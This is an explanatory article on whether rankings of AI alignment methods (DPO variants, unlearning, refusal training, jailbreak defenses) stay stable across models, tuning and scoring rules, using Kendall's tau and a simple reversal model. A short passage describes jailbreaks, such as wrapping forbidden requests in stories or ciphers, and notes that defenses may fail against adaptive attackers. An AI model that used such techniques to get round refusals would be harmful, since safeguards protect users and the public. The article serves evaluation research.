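# How stable are rankings of alignment techniques across models, modalities and setups

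## What is being ranked and how stability is measured

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model safer or better behaved. Most apply to large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing before developers adapt them into assistants and agents. Developers have dozens of techniques to choose from, and their main guide is research papers in which researchers test several techniques side by side and rank them by score. Each ranking usually comes from a narrow experiment, with one or two small models and one scoring rule.

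Rank stability is the degree to which the order of the methods stays the same when the setup changes. The setup is everything an experimenter holds constant while comparing the methods: the base model and its size, the training data, the effort spent on tuning, the score, the attack, and the surrounding software. Readers nearly always want to use a ranking in another setup, often on a larger and newer model, so an order that holds only in the original setup is of limited use to them. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that rankings are stable. It kept three models and five alignment benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) unchanged, varied only details such as the prompt wording and the scoring rule, and found that at least one pair of models traded places on every benchmark.

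### Preference optimization and the DPO loss

Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Preference optimization normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. The usual score is a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge, typically a strong language model, prefers the trained model's answer to that of a fixed opponent. A high win rate is good, but it also reflects the judge's biases. Many judges favor long answers, so AlpacaEval 2, a common test, has a version that corrects for length.

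Until 2023 the standard recipe had two steps. Developers first trained a separate reward model to imitate human judgments, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that both steps collapse into one. Their argument starts from the same goal, which is to maximize

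$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from a reference model. The best possible π for this goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that expression for the reward gives

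$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels in any comparison between them. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, following the Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the chance of a person preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Put together, these steps yield the loss that direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes:

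$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π_θ is the model in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expectation is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model from which training starts. Each fraction therefore measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and the loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's.

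The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of a preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47, so the pair continues to push the model to change. With β = 0.5, the same shift gives 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, and training on that pair has nearly stopped. A smaller β thus lets the model move further from the reference model. The gradient also gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

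This matters for rankings because two papers can each report a result for DPO but use different reference models, values of β, learning rates and preference data. Rival methods leave similar choices open. SimPO drops the reference model and sets a fixed margin between the answers, while IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a target margin. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) wrote DPO and seven rivals in one notation, tuned them all, and found no rival clearly ahead of DPO.

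### Unlearning, refusal training and jailbreak defenses

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The target may be private data, a copyrighted book or instructions useful for building weapons. Most methods train the model further with a loss that penalizes the unwanted material (the "forget set") and a second term that protects performance on everything else (the "retain set"). A method must achieve both removal and retained usefulness to score well. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) adds a privacy score, which is high when the model behaves like one that was never trained on the forget set. Too much forgetting can lower this score, because odd responses to a topic reveal that it was removed.

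Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A developer collects such requests and either fine-tunes the model on them paired with refusals or uses preference pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer. The obvious measure is the share of harmful requests that the model still answers, with lower being better. Because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly, careful evaluations also count refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in *SafetyRepro*, covers this exaggerated refusal.

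A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or a cipher. Jailbreak defenses work at run time and usually don't change the model's weights. One defense screens incoming prompts with a classifier, another adds a warning to the instructions, and a third checks the answer before the user sees it. Defenses are scored mainly by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. A good defense keeps this rate low without blocking many ordinary users or adding much delay. The rate depends on both the defense and the attack, so a defense that stops a published list of old jailbreaks may do little against an attacker who has studied that defense.

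### From scores to an order

A leaderboard sorts methods by a single number. If each method has only one score, there is little to decide except whether higher is better, as with win rates, or lower is better, as with attack success rates. But three of the four families need at least two scores, so most of the work is in combining them before sorting. Suppose one defense has 5% attack success and blocks 10% of harmless prompts, while another has 8% attack success and blocks 1%. The first ranks higher if only attacks count. If both kinds of error have equal weight, the second ranks higher, with a total of 9 points against 15.

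Dorna and colleagues combine their three unlearning scores with a harmonic mean, so a single weak score sharply lowers a method's overall result. GradDiff forgets the most in their comparison but ranks last of eight because its privacy score is close to zero. The top three methods are SimNPO at 0.53, RMU at 0.52 and UNDIAL at 0.42, so the gap between first and second is a tenth of the gap between second and third. Ranks alone omit the size of these gaps, which is a large part of what a reader needs to judge whether the order will hold.

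### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

To measure agreement between two rankings of the same methods, most studies use a rank correlation, a number from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). Kendall's tau works pair by pair. With n methods there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same method ahead and discordant if they disagree. Writing n_c and n_d for the two counts,

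$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

When there are no ties, the share of pairs in reversed order is (1 − τ)/2, which makes published values easier to interpret. In *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a leaderboard of 12 language models has an average tau of 0.42 when the test configuration changes, which means that about 29% of the 66 pairs swap. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports values from 0.96 to 1 when only the statistical model behind a chatbot leaderboard changes, so at most 2% of pairs swap. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use the share of agreeing pairs directly and call it decision accuracy. They apply it when a developer ranks options on small models and hopes that the order carries over to a large one.

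Ties need a correction. The variant called tau-b divides by

$$\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}$$

instead, where n_0 is the number of all pairs and n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. Without it, even two identical rankings that contain ties would fall short of 1.

Spearman's rho looks at how far each method moves. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks, and there are no ties,

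$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so one method that falls from first to last place lowers rho more than several that shift by one place. Rho and Kendall's tau usually lead to the same conclusion, but their values are not interchangeable, and rho tends to be larger when agreement is moderate.

### Winner, top group and full order

Suppose four methods finish in the order ABCD in one setup and BADC in another. Of the six pairs, A–B and C–D have swapped and the other four have kept their order, so tau = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Every method has moved by one place, so rho = 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.60. The winner changes from A to B, but a shortlist of the top two would contain the same methods in both setups.

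Other orders give the same tau with quite different consequences:

| Order in the new setup (old order ABCD) | Tau | Rho | Same winner? | Same top pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADC | 0.33 | 0.60 | no | yes |
| ACDB | 0.33 | 0.40 | yes | no |
| BCAD | 0.33 | 0.40 | no | no |
| ABDC | 0.67 | 0.80 | yes | yes |

A ranking can be stable in several senses, and which one matters depends on the reader. A company that will deploy one method wants to know whether the same method stays on top. A team that can try several methods on its own model cares about the top group, meaning the highest-ranked methods whose scores nobody can reliably tell apart. The full order mainly interests researchers who want to explain why some methods work better than others. It is also the hardest to preserve, since a swap between the two worst methods lowers tau as much as a swap between the two best.

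*RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026), a study of software that reads documents, therefore reports tau together with top-k churn, the fraction of the k best systems that drop out of the top k in the new setup. For BADC the churn is 1 when k = 1 and 0 when k = 2. Even churn doesn't measure how much performance a user loses when the ranking changes. If A leads B by half a point in one setup and trails by half a point in the next, a user who stayed with A loses half a point, which hardly anyone would notice. A loss of 20 points would matter much more, but it could produce the same tau.

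When few methods are compared, their rankings can correlate fairly well by chance. Four methods can finish in 24 different orders, and 9 of these have a tau of 0.33 or more with any given order. A random order would therefore look at least as stable as BADC 38% of the time, and would match perfectly once in 24 times. Papers on alignment methods often compare only four or five, so a single tau from such a paper is weak evidence of stability or instability.

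### Why an order changes

A simple model of scores helps to separate the reasons for a reversal. Write the score of method m in setup s as a sum:

score = overall average + method effect + setup effect + interaction + noise

The method effect is how much better or worse a method does than other methods, averaged over all the setups of interest. The setup effect is what a setup adds to every method's score. For example, a stronger base model may raise all win rates by ten points. The interaction is the part of the score specific to one pairing of method and setup, as when an unlearning method works well on one model's architecture and badly on another's. Noise is the variation between repeats of the same run.

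Both training and scoring add noise. A training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the data. Scoring is also random because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two sources separately for methods that improve AI agents by rewriting their prompts and notes. On the noisiest benchmark, their combined effect was so large that a comparison with one run per method identified the best of four methods only 33% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

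Now compare two methods in the same setup. The overall average and the setup effect are the same for both and cancel, which is why a harder test that lowers every score need not disturb the order. What remains is the gap between the method effects, D, plus the difference between two interactions and the difference between two noise terms. If interaction and noise are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s_I and s_e, then the observed gap has mean D and variance 2(s_I² + s_e²). The order goes against the average whenever that gap is negative, and the chance of this is

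$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-D}{\sqrt{2\,(s_I^2 + s_e^2)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. The closest published relative is in Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, who calculate the chance that a gap keeps its sign in a repeat experiment as Φ(gap/σ). Their model has a method effect, an effect of the training sample that all methods share, and noise, but no separate interaction.

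The table uses s_I = 2 and s_e = 1 percentage points, so the denominator is √10, or about 3.2 points. For several gaps, it gives the chance of a reversal, the chance of a reversal without the noise, and the chance that two new setups disagree about the order.

| Average gap D | Reversal, one seed | Reversal, no noise at all | Two setups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% | 36% | 47% |
| 3 points | 17% | 14% | 28% |
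| 5 points | 6% | 4% | 11% |
| 10 points | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

A method with a true one-point advantage ranks lower more than a third of the time, while one with a ten-point advantage ranks lower less than once in a thousand. The last column applies when comparing two papers, because each published ranking is a draw from one setup. At a gap of one point, two papers would contradict each other nearly half the time even if neither made a mistake.

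Each of the formula's assumptions can fail. Close relatives, such as two variants of DPO, probably benefit from the same base models, so their interactions partly cancel. If the correlation between those interactions is 0.5, the chance of reversal at a five-point gap drops from 6% to 2%. Training collapses make reversals more likely. If a method occasionally ruins a model, its results have a longer tail than the normal curve allows, and even a ten-point lead is less safe than the table suggests. s_I also depends on the range of setups, and should be smaller across two models of the same family than across text and images. Nobody observes D directly. A method that comes first in one setup probably owes part of its lead to a lucky seed or a setup that happens to suit it, so the published gap tends to overstate the average gap.

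The two middle columns of the table are nearly the same. Averaging over k seeds divides the noise variance by k but does not change the interaction. With enough seeds, an experimenter can be almost certain that A beats B on this model with this data and still face a 36% chance that B wins on the next model. Error bars from repeated seeds describe only the noise, so a reader who takes them as a forecast for other models will be overconfident.

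How much this matters in practice depends on the relative sizes of s_I and s_e, which differ between fields. In the agent experiments of Zeng and colleagues, repeated runs of one method often differed more from each other than the methods did, so further runs would help a lot. In anomaly detection, *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) found that seeds contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty of a ranking, while the choice of hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and the number of datasets contributed a great deal. Measuring s_I and s_e separately requires running the same methods in several setups, with several seeds in each. A grid with one seed per cell gives only the sum s_I² + s_e², and a reversal in such a grid could come from either part.

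The standard sample-size formula, which Zeng and colleagues apply to runs, also works for setups. Detecting a gap Δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 15.7 × (variance of one score)/Δ² observations per method. If s_e = 1, sixteen seeds are enough to detect a one-point gap within a single setup. Detecting that A is one point better on average across setups takes 79 setups, because the variance is then s_I² + s_e² = 5. A three-point gap takes nine setups, which is still more than the one or two models that most such rankings use.

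## Four views on whether the order holds

Almost no comparison of alignment methods covers nine setups, let alone 79, so researchers have to judge from limited evidence whether a published ranking will carry over to other setups. Some think a small group of methods leads almost everywhere, while others think each base model has its own ranking. A third group thinks most of the ranking disappears once every method gets the same tuning, and a fourth thinks it depends on the scoring rule about as much as on the methods. These groups seldom argue with each other directly, and nearly all their members accept part of a rival view.

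### A top group holds

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, make the case for a stable top group. Most of them work at Google Research, and they compared seventeen algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Five did best: DPO, IPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N. REINFORCE is a plain reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. GRPO rewards an answer for beating the average of several answers to the same prompt, and Best-of-N trains a model to imitate the best of several answers it has written. The argument has four premises:

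1. Earlier papers tested each new algorithm against a few inconsistent baselines with little tuning, so their disagreements are weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.
2. If every algorithm gets the same compute budget, and a sweep over settings chosen with advice from its inventors, neglect no longer explains a poor result.
3. Under those conditions, the same handful of algorithms led on two tasks and with two kinds of reward.
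4. The leaders have something in common. They pursue the reward fairly directly, without the tight limits on each update that PPO, the older standard algorithm, imposes.

If all four hold, a developer can use any of the five as is and expect it to do well on a new task.

The fourth premise matters most for stability because it gives a reason to expect the group to carry over to untested setups, but it is also the weakest. Spangher and colleagues inferred it after seeing their results, partly because the best runs tended to use a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. Yet in two of their three settings, the best DPO run used the strongest penalty available.

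Spangher and colleagues also claim less than the word "ranked" suggests, because they defend a group of techniques without ordering its members. They tested a single small base model and leave others to future work. Even on their own two tasks, the group is loose. IPO beat the starting model 69% of the time at summarizing, but only 51% of the time in conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

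### The order belongs to the pairing of method and model

Ranking methods on one base model can't separate a method's own effect from its interaction with that model. This does little harm if interactions are small, but Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, and Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, argue that they are large enough to change the winner. Li trained one family of models at several sizes and saw SimPO go from last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. Yu and colleagues tested twenty unlearning methods in agents built on three base models, and a different method won on each.

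Both works also explain why a method's success should depend on the model. What a model still has to learn from a method depends on what it can already do. At 7 billion parameters, Li's models solved most of the math problems in the test, and Li attributes much of the remaining difference between methods to whether the model wrote its answers in the expected format. In the *K-Bench* experiments, unlearning could damage a model's ability to follow the format an agent needs to use tools. One recipe broke 98% of the agent's runs on one base model and 9% on another. If methods succeed and fail in this way, a method is good only for a given model, and the only reliable test is on the model a developer will deploy. Li gives the same advice and concludes that "which algorithm is best depends on where you measure".

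Yu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a leaderboard built on one model shows "a method-by-model interaction rather than a portable capability". Their figures support a weaker one. The choice of method accounts for 64% of the variation in their scores and the interaction for 24%, so a leaderboard from one model mostly reflects the methods, though the interaction is large enough to change which method wins. The 64% also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a few that ruin every model would raise it without making the ranking of the good methods any more stable.

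They also partly hold the opposite view. They write that the reshuffle is "confined to the top band", because the methods that break the agent tend to do so on every base model. A developer could then use another model's leaderboard to learn which methods to avoid, though not which to choose. But this finding comes from a grid of only six methods. The reshuffle goes further on the full leaderboard of twenty, where a method called FLAT came first on one base model and broke the agent on the other two.

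### Tuned methods barely differ

Published methods differ in more than their loss functions. They also differ in whether SFT is a separate stage or part of the loss, and in whether they have an adjustable parameter such as β. When a paper compares two methods and credits the new loss for the difference in results, that difference may come from these other features. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β parameter to ASFT, which originally had none, and its win rate on a summarization task rose by 43 points. Inventors also have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its rivals.

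If the leads in published rankings come mostly from such inequalities, those leads should vanish when every method gets the same stages and the same search over settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran that experiment for DPO and its relatives, and report that the advantages "often disappear". On this view, two papers rank the methods in opposite orders because the research teams spent their effort differently, while the methods themselves are about equally good.

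Li provides further support, finding that none of 19 DPO variants did significantly better than the original. Li cites a precedent from image generation, where Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that most variants of generative adversarial networks did no better than the first version once the comparison was fair. However, Li used each variant's published default settings, so the methods were not equally tuned. The comparison also had limited power to find differences, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence that the variants perform the same as DPO. DPO's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with five seeds per method, the usual sample-size formula gives 80% power only for gaps of about four points or more. The best variant scored 4.1 points above DPO and still missed Li's strict threshold for significance.

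Gorbatovski and colleagues don't believe that all methods are equal either, despite calling the differences "a blur" in their title. On two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found one difference that remained after tuning, with pairwise methods outperforming pointwise ones. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, while pointwise losses push each answer's score up or down separately. The difference was hardly visible on a 3-billion-parameter model. Their explanation is that it appears when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. So they accept that pairwise methods lead, by an amount that depends on the model and the task, but they reject the finer order within each group.

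### The order records the scoring rule

Dorna and colleagues warn that "different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings" of the same unlearning methods. Methods trade off forgetting, usefulness and privacy, and researchers have not agreed on how to weigh these goals, so anyone who wants a single ranking must choose a weighting.

The scoring rule also affects the ranking earlier, during tuning, when developers train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. The privacy scores in their comparison need a reference model trained without the forget set, which a developer in practice doesn't have. They therefore chose among versions by forgetting and usefulness alone, and included privacy only in the final ranking. Even if all methods are tuned equally, one can lose because its most private version was discarded during tuning. They note that the rule for choosing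 versions can change the ranking considerably.

They don't say that the score matters as much as the method, and they still name SimNPO and RMU as strong performers. That stronger claim needs evidence about the size of the effect, and the most striking evidence comes from rankings of models. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues found that details of the test setup changed scores more than the choice of model did on four of five benchmarks, though only slightly more on XSTest. On ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognize hateful text, two test setups disagreed about the full order of three models 78% of the time. Random orders would disagree 83% of the time, since three models can finish in six orders. *There Is No Neutral Harness* traces the problem to individual questions, where on average 85% of the answers that earned a model credit became wrong under some other, equally defensible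 configuration.

How far this carries over to methods is uncertain. The three models on ToxiGen all scored high and close together, so small disturbances could reorder them. Models trained from the same base model by different methods also share many of its tendencies, such as how it formats an answer, and a change of scoring rule that affects them all equally would not change their order. But some methods change those tendencies. For example, in Li's results at 7 billion parameters, SimPO falls from first of five to fourth when the answers are read more leniently.

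### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they lead one to expect from a new experiment, and each has one that suits it best.

| View | Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A top group holds | Tune all methods again on new tasks, rewards and base models | The same methods fill the top places, with low churn and a high rank correlation |
| The order belongs to the pairing | Cross methods with base models, tune every combination, repeat with several seeds | The same reversals recur, and the interaction stays well above the noise |
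| Tuned methods barely differ | Raise the tuning budget of every method to the same level | Gaps shrink toward the noise |
| The order records the scoring rule | Score the same trained models by another defensible rule | A new order, without any new training |

The prediction of a stable top group is easy to test. If two setups each picked their five best of seventeen methods at random, the two lists would share about one and a half methods on average, and four or more only 1% of the time. Retuning every method on one new base model would therefore be quite informative. Testing the scoring rule takes even less compute because nothing has to be retrained, which also means that neither tuning nor training seeds can explain a new order. Dorna and colleagues have released their trained models for this kind of work.

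Separating an interaction from unequal tuning is much harder. Suppose methods A and B can both reach 60% on two base models, but A needs a low learning rate on the first model and a high one on the second, and B needs the reverse. An experimenter who uses the low rate throughout will find that A wins on the first model and B on the second, and repeating the runs with new seeds will give the same results. The apparent interaction disappears once the learning rate is tuned separately for each method on each model.

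Neither Li nor Yu and colleagues ran such a search. Li used fixed settings, and Yu and colleagues matched the training budget across methods without tuning each one. The reversals they found therefore fit their own view only slightly better than the view that methods barely differ. The best evidence for an interaction that survives tuning comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who ran a search at both model sizes and found that pairwise methods had a clear lead at 8 billion parameters but not at 3 billion.

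### Where the views are compatible

The top group can be stable even if the scoring rule strongly affects the ranking. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rankings of six models under twelve wordings of the judge's instructions had an average tau of 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the fifteen pairs of models swapped. The safest and the least safe model almost never moved, and the swaps were mostly among the four in between. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for thirteen models. One stayed among the three safest in every condition, while those in the middle moved most. This is partly because a model at the end of a list has neighbors on only one side. The pattern would also be expected if changing the score adds a disturbance of roughly fixed size, which would reorder models with small gaps between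 them but not those with large gaps.

Alignment methods may well behave differently from models. Researchers copy what works, so strong methods tend to resemble each other and score alike, while failed methods can score far lower. The unstable part of the ranking would then be the top, where Yu and colleagues found it, and that is the part developers care about most.

The idea of a top group also fits with the idea that tuned methods barely differ, since leaders that nobody can tell apart are a top group by definition. Spangher and Gorbatovski seem to conflict largely because their claims differ in scope. Among Spangher's seventeen algorithms, one won at most 42% of its comparisons with the untreated starting model and another won up to 75%, which is clearly more than a slight difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues claim only that close relatives of DPO that learn from a fixed set of preferences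 barely differ. DPO does well in both studies, but this agreement is weaker than it looks, because Spangher's version collects new preferences during training and Gorbatovski's does not.

The main disagreement is over how a developer should use a ranking to choose a method for a different setup. Spangher and colleagues would pick from the top group, and Li would run the comparison again. Someone persuaded by Gorbatovski would use plain DPO and put the effort into tuning it. Dorna and colleagues would first ask which score the developer cares about.

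### The points in dispute

Which of these answers is right depends on six questions. The first four come from the studies above, and the last two extend the same arguments to jailbreak defenses and to models that handle images or sound.

- Tuning: how much of a published lead remains when every method gets the same search? If little remains, many reversals between papers need no other explanation.
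- Model size: does an order found on a small model hold on a large one? Li denies this and objects that Spangher and colleagues, who worked at a single size, could not have detected a reversal. They could reply that Li's own reversal comes from one family of models, one math test and untuned settings.
- Score: does the order change when only the scoring rule does? If so, some apparent effects of size or base model may be effects of the score, as Li's result for SimPO suggests.
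- Base model: do the same methods lead on models of similar size from different developers? Yu and colleagues found three winners on three models, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same leading group on two.
- Attack: does a defense that stops one jailbreak better than its rivals also stop others better? An attack is part of the scoring rule, but it can also interact with a defense as a base model does with a training method. Effort matters on this side as well. A defense may rank first only because nobody has tried hard to break it.
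- Modality: does an order found on text hold for images and sound? A change of modality usually brings a new base model, new data and a new score along with it, so a reversal would fit several of the views equally well. An order that survived all of those changes at once would be strong evidence for a top group.

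## Do differences between methods survive equal tuning?

"Equal tuning" can mean that every method runs with the same settings, that every method gets the same number of tries, or that researchers tune each method until it stops improving. The same methods can rank differently under these standards. The best evidence on tuning comes from preference optimization, where several research groups have tested the methods across a range of settings on public data.

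### Putting every method through the same stages

ORPO and ASFT are hard to compare with DPO in their published form, because their inventors skip the separate SFT stage. They add a preference loss to the ordinary SFT loss and train the base model once. Both methods score an answer by its log odds,

$$r_{\mathrm{odds}}(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{1-\pi(y|x)},$$

where π(y|x) is an average probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. ORPO's preference loss is pairwise. ASFT's is pointwise, and it simplifies because the logistic function undoes the log odds:

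$$L_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log \pi(y_w|x) - \log\left(1-\pi(y_l|x)\right).$$

The first term is already the SFT loss on the preferred answer, so the one-stage recipe includes that loss twice. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore expected better results from a separate SFT stage followed by the preference loss alone.

On Llama 3.1 8B, adding a separate SFT stage raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. Both gains disappeared when the second stage kept the SFT loss. DPO scored 23.4% on the same data, so ORPO as published was almost nine points behind DPO, but with the SFT stage it was slightly ahead.

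ORPO and ASFT also lacked an adjustable β, which they in effect fix at 1. Making β adjustable added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on Llama 8B. The ASFT gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eight methods after tuning.

### What the sweep left standing

Gorbatovski and colleagues put all eight methods in the same form, then tried at least six values of β for each method on each model, usually with three or four learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days. The table shows each method's best result in each of five setups. The summary column gives the share of 500 comparisons in which the method's summary beat a reference summary. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the math columns give average accuracy on six tests.

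| Method | Type of loss | Llama 3B, summaries | Llama 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Qwen 7B, math | Qwen 14B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
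| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The split between pairwise and pointwise losses is clear on Llama 8B, where the group averages differ by 5.1 points, and on Qwen 14B, where they differ by 1.5. Mistral 7B, which is not in the table, shows the same split on chat, though SimPO beat Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points. On Qwen 7B the groups overlap, and SimPO scores below two pointwise methods. On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

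The grouping held across three model families, though not on every model, and the top method varied. ORPO came first on Llama 8B, IPO on Mistral and DPO on both Qwen models. On ArenaHard, a different chat benchmark, SimPO came first for both Llama 8B and Mistral. Kendall's tau between the full rankings for Llama 8B chat and Qwen 14B math is 0.64, so 5 of the 28 pairs of methods are in opposite order. Between Llama 8B chat and the summaries, it is −0.18, so the summary ranking does not help predict the chat ranking.

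DPO, IPO and ORPO rank among the top four of eight methods in every chat and math setup, including Mistral. SimPO is less consistent and ranks sixth on Llama 3B chat and on Qwen 7B. The rankings in those two setups are surprisingly similar, given that most of the gaps between methods in each look like noise. Only two pairs of methods swap places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.86. Two random rankings of eight methods would agree that closely about once in a thousand times.

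The statistical evidence for the grouping is weaker than it looks. Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. On Llama 8B, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest gap on each of four chat scores, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. But all four scores come from the same trained models, so they are not independent evidence. The error bars seem to reflect only variation in the scoring, since even the untrained Qwen models have them. Nobody knows how much each method's scores would change if the training were repeated with a new seed.

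The tuning was not perfectly equal either. On Llama 8B, SimPO got a single learning rate and seven values of β, while ORPO got 24 hyperparameter combinations. On the Qwen models, ORPO got thirteen values of β and DPO only six. DPO still came first on Qwen, which makes its result more convincing.

### Why the type of loss might matter

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to pointwise training also adjusting the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Raising the scores of both answers by the same amount usually changes a pointwise loss but never changes a pairwise one. Adjusting this level doesn't affect which answer the model prefers, and it uses capacity that could have gone into correcting pairs the model still orders wrongly.

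They checked the idea with tiny networks of one to eight hidden units that learned to order pairs of artificial answers. When all prompts had the same overall level, every loss reached the same accuracy. When half of the prompts had a raised level, the pairwise losses did better at three hidden units, but the advantage vanished above four. This matches the larger experiments, where the gap appears in only some setups. However, the explanation was found after the fact, and a network with three hidden units is very different from a language model.

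More direct evidence comes from methods that share a score and differ only in how the loss uses it. ORPO and ASFT both use log odds, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on Llama 8B and by 2.0 on Qwen 14B. DPO and ORPO are both pairwise but use different scores, and they are 1.4 points apart on Llama 8B and tied on Qwen 14B. Cal-DPO, the best of the pointwise group on both math columns, also has a pairwise term in its loss.

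However, the type of loss matters more than the score only among reasonable scores. The same experiments include a pairwise loss built on a score called forward KL, which reached 28.4% on Qwen 14B. That is below all four pointwise methods in the table and 4.4 points below DPO, a bigger difference than the one between the pairwise and pointwise groups. Forward KL was run with only one learning rate on that model, so poor tuning may explain some of the shortfall.

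### How finely a 17-way comparison can rank

Spangher and colleagues tuned far more algorithms, but each more coarsely. For each algorithm, they tried three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one parameter specific to that algorithm, which makes 27 combinations. In total, they did over 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They picked the best runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts, then had a 7-billion-parameter judge model compare each winner with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

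| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| RSO (rejection sampling) | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. The difference between two algorithms has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat less if both answer the same prompts, so a gap needs to be around 10 points to be convincing. GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summaries is too small. DPO's lead over PPO is just about large enough on both tasks, but 17 algorithms make 136 pairs, and a few would show a gap this large by chance.

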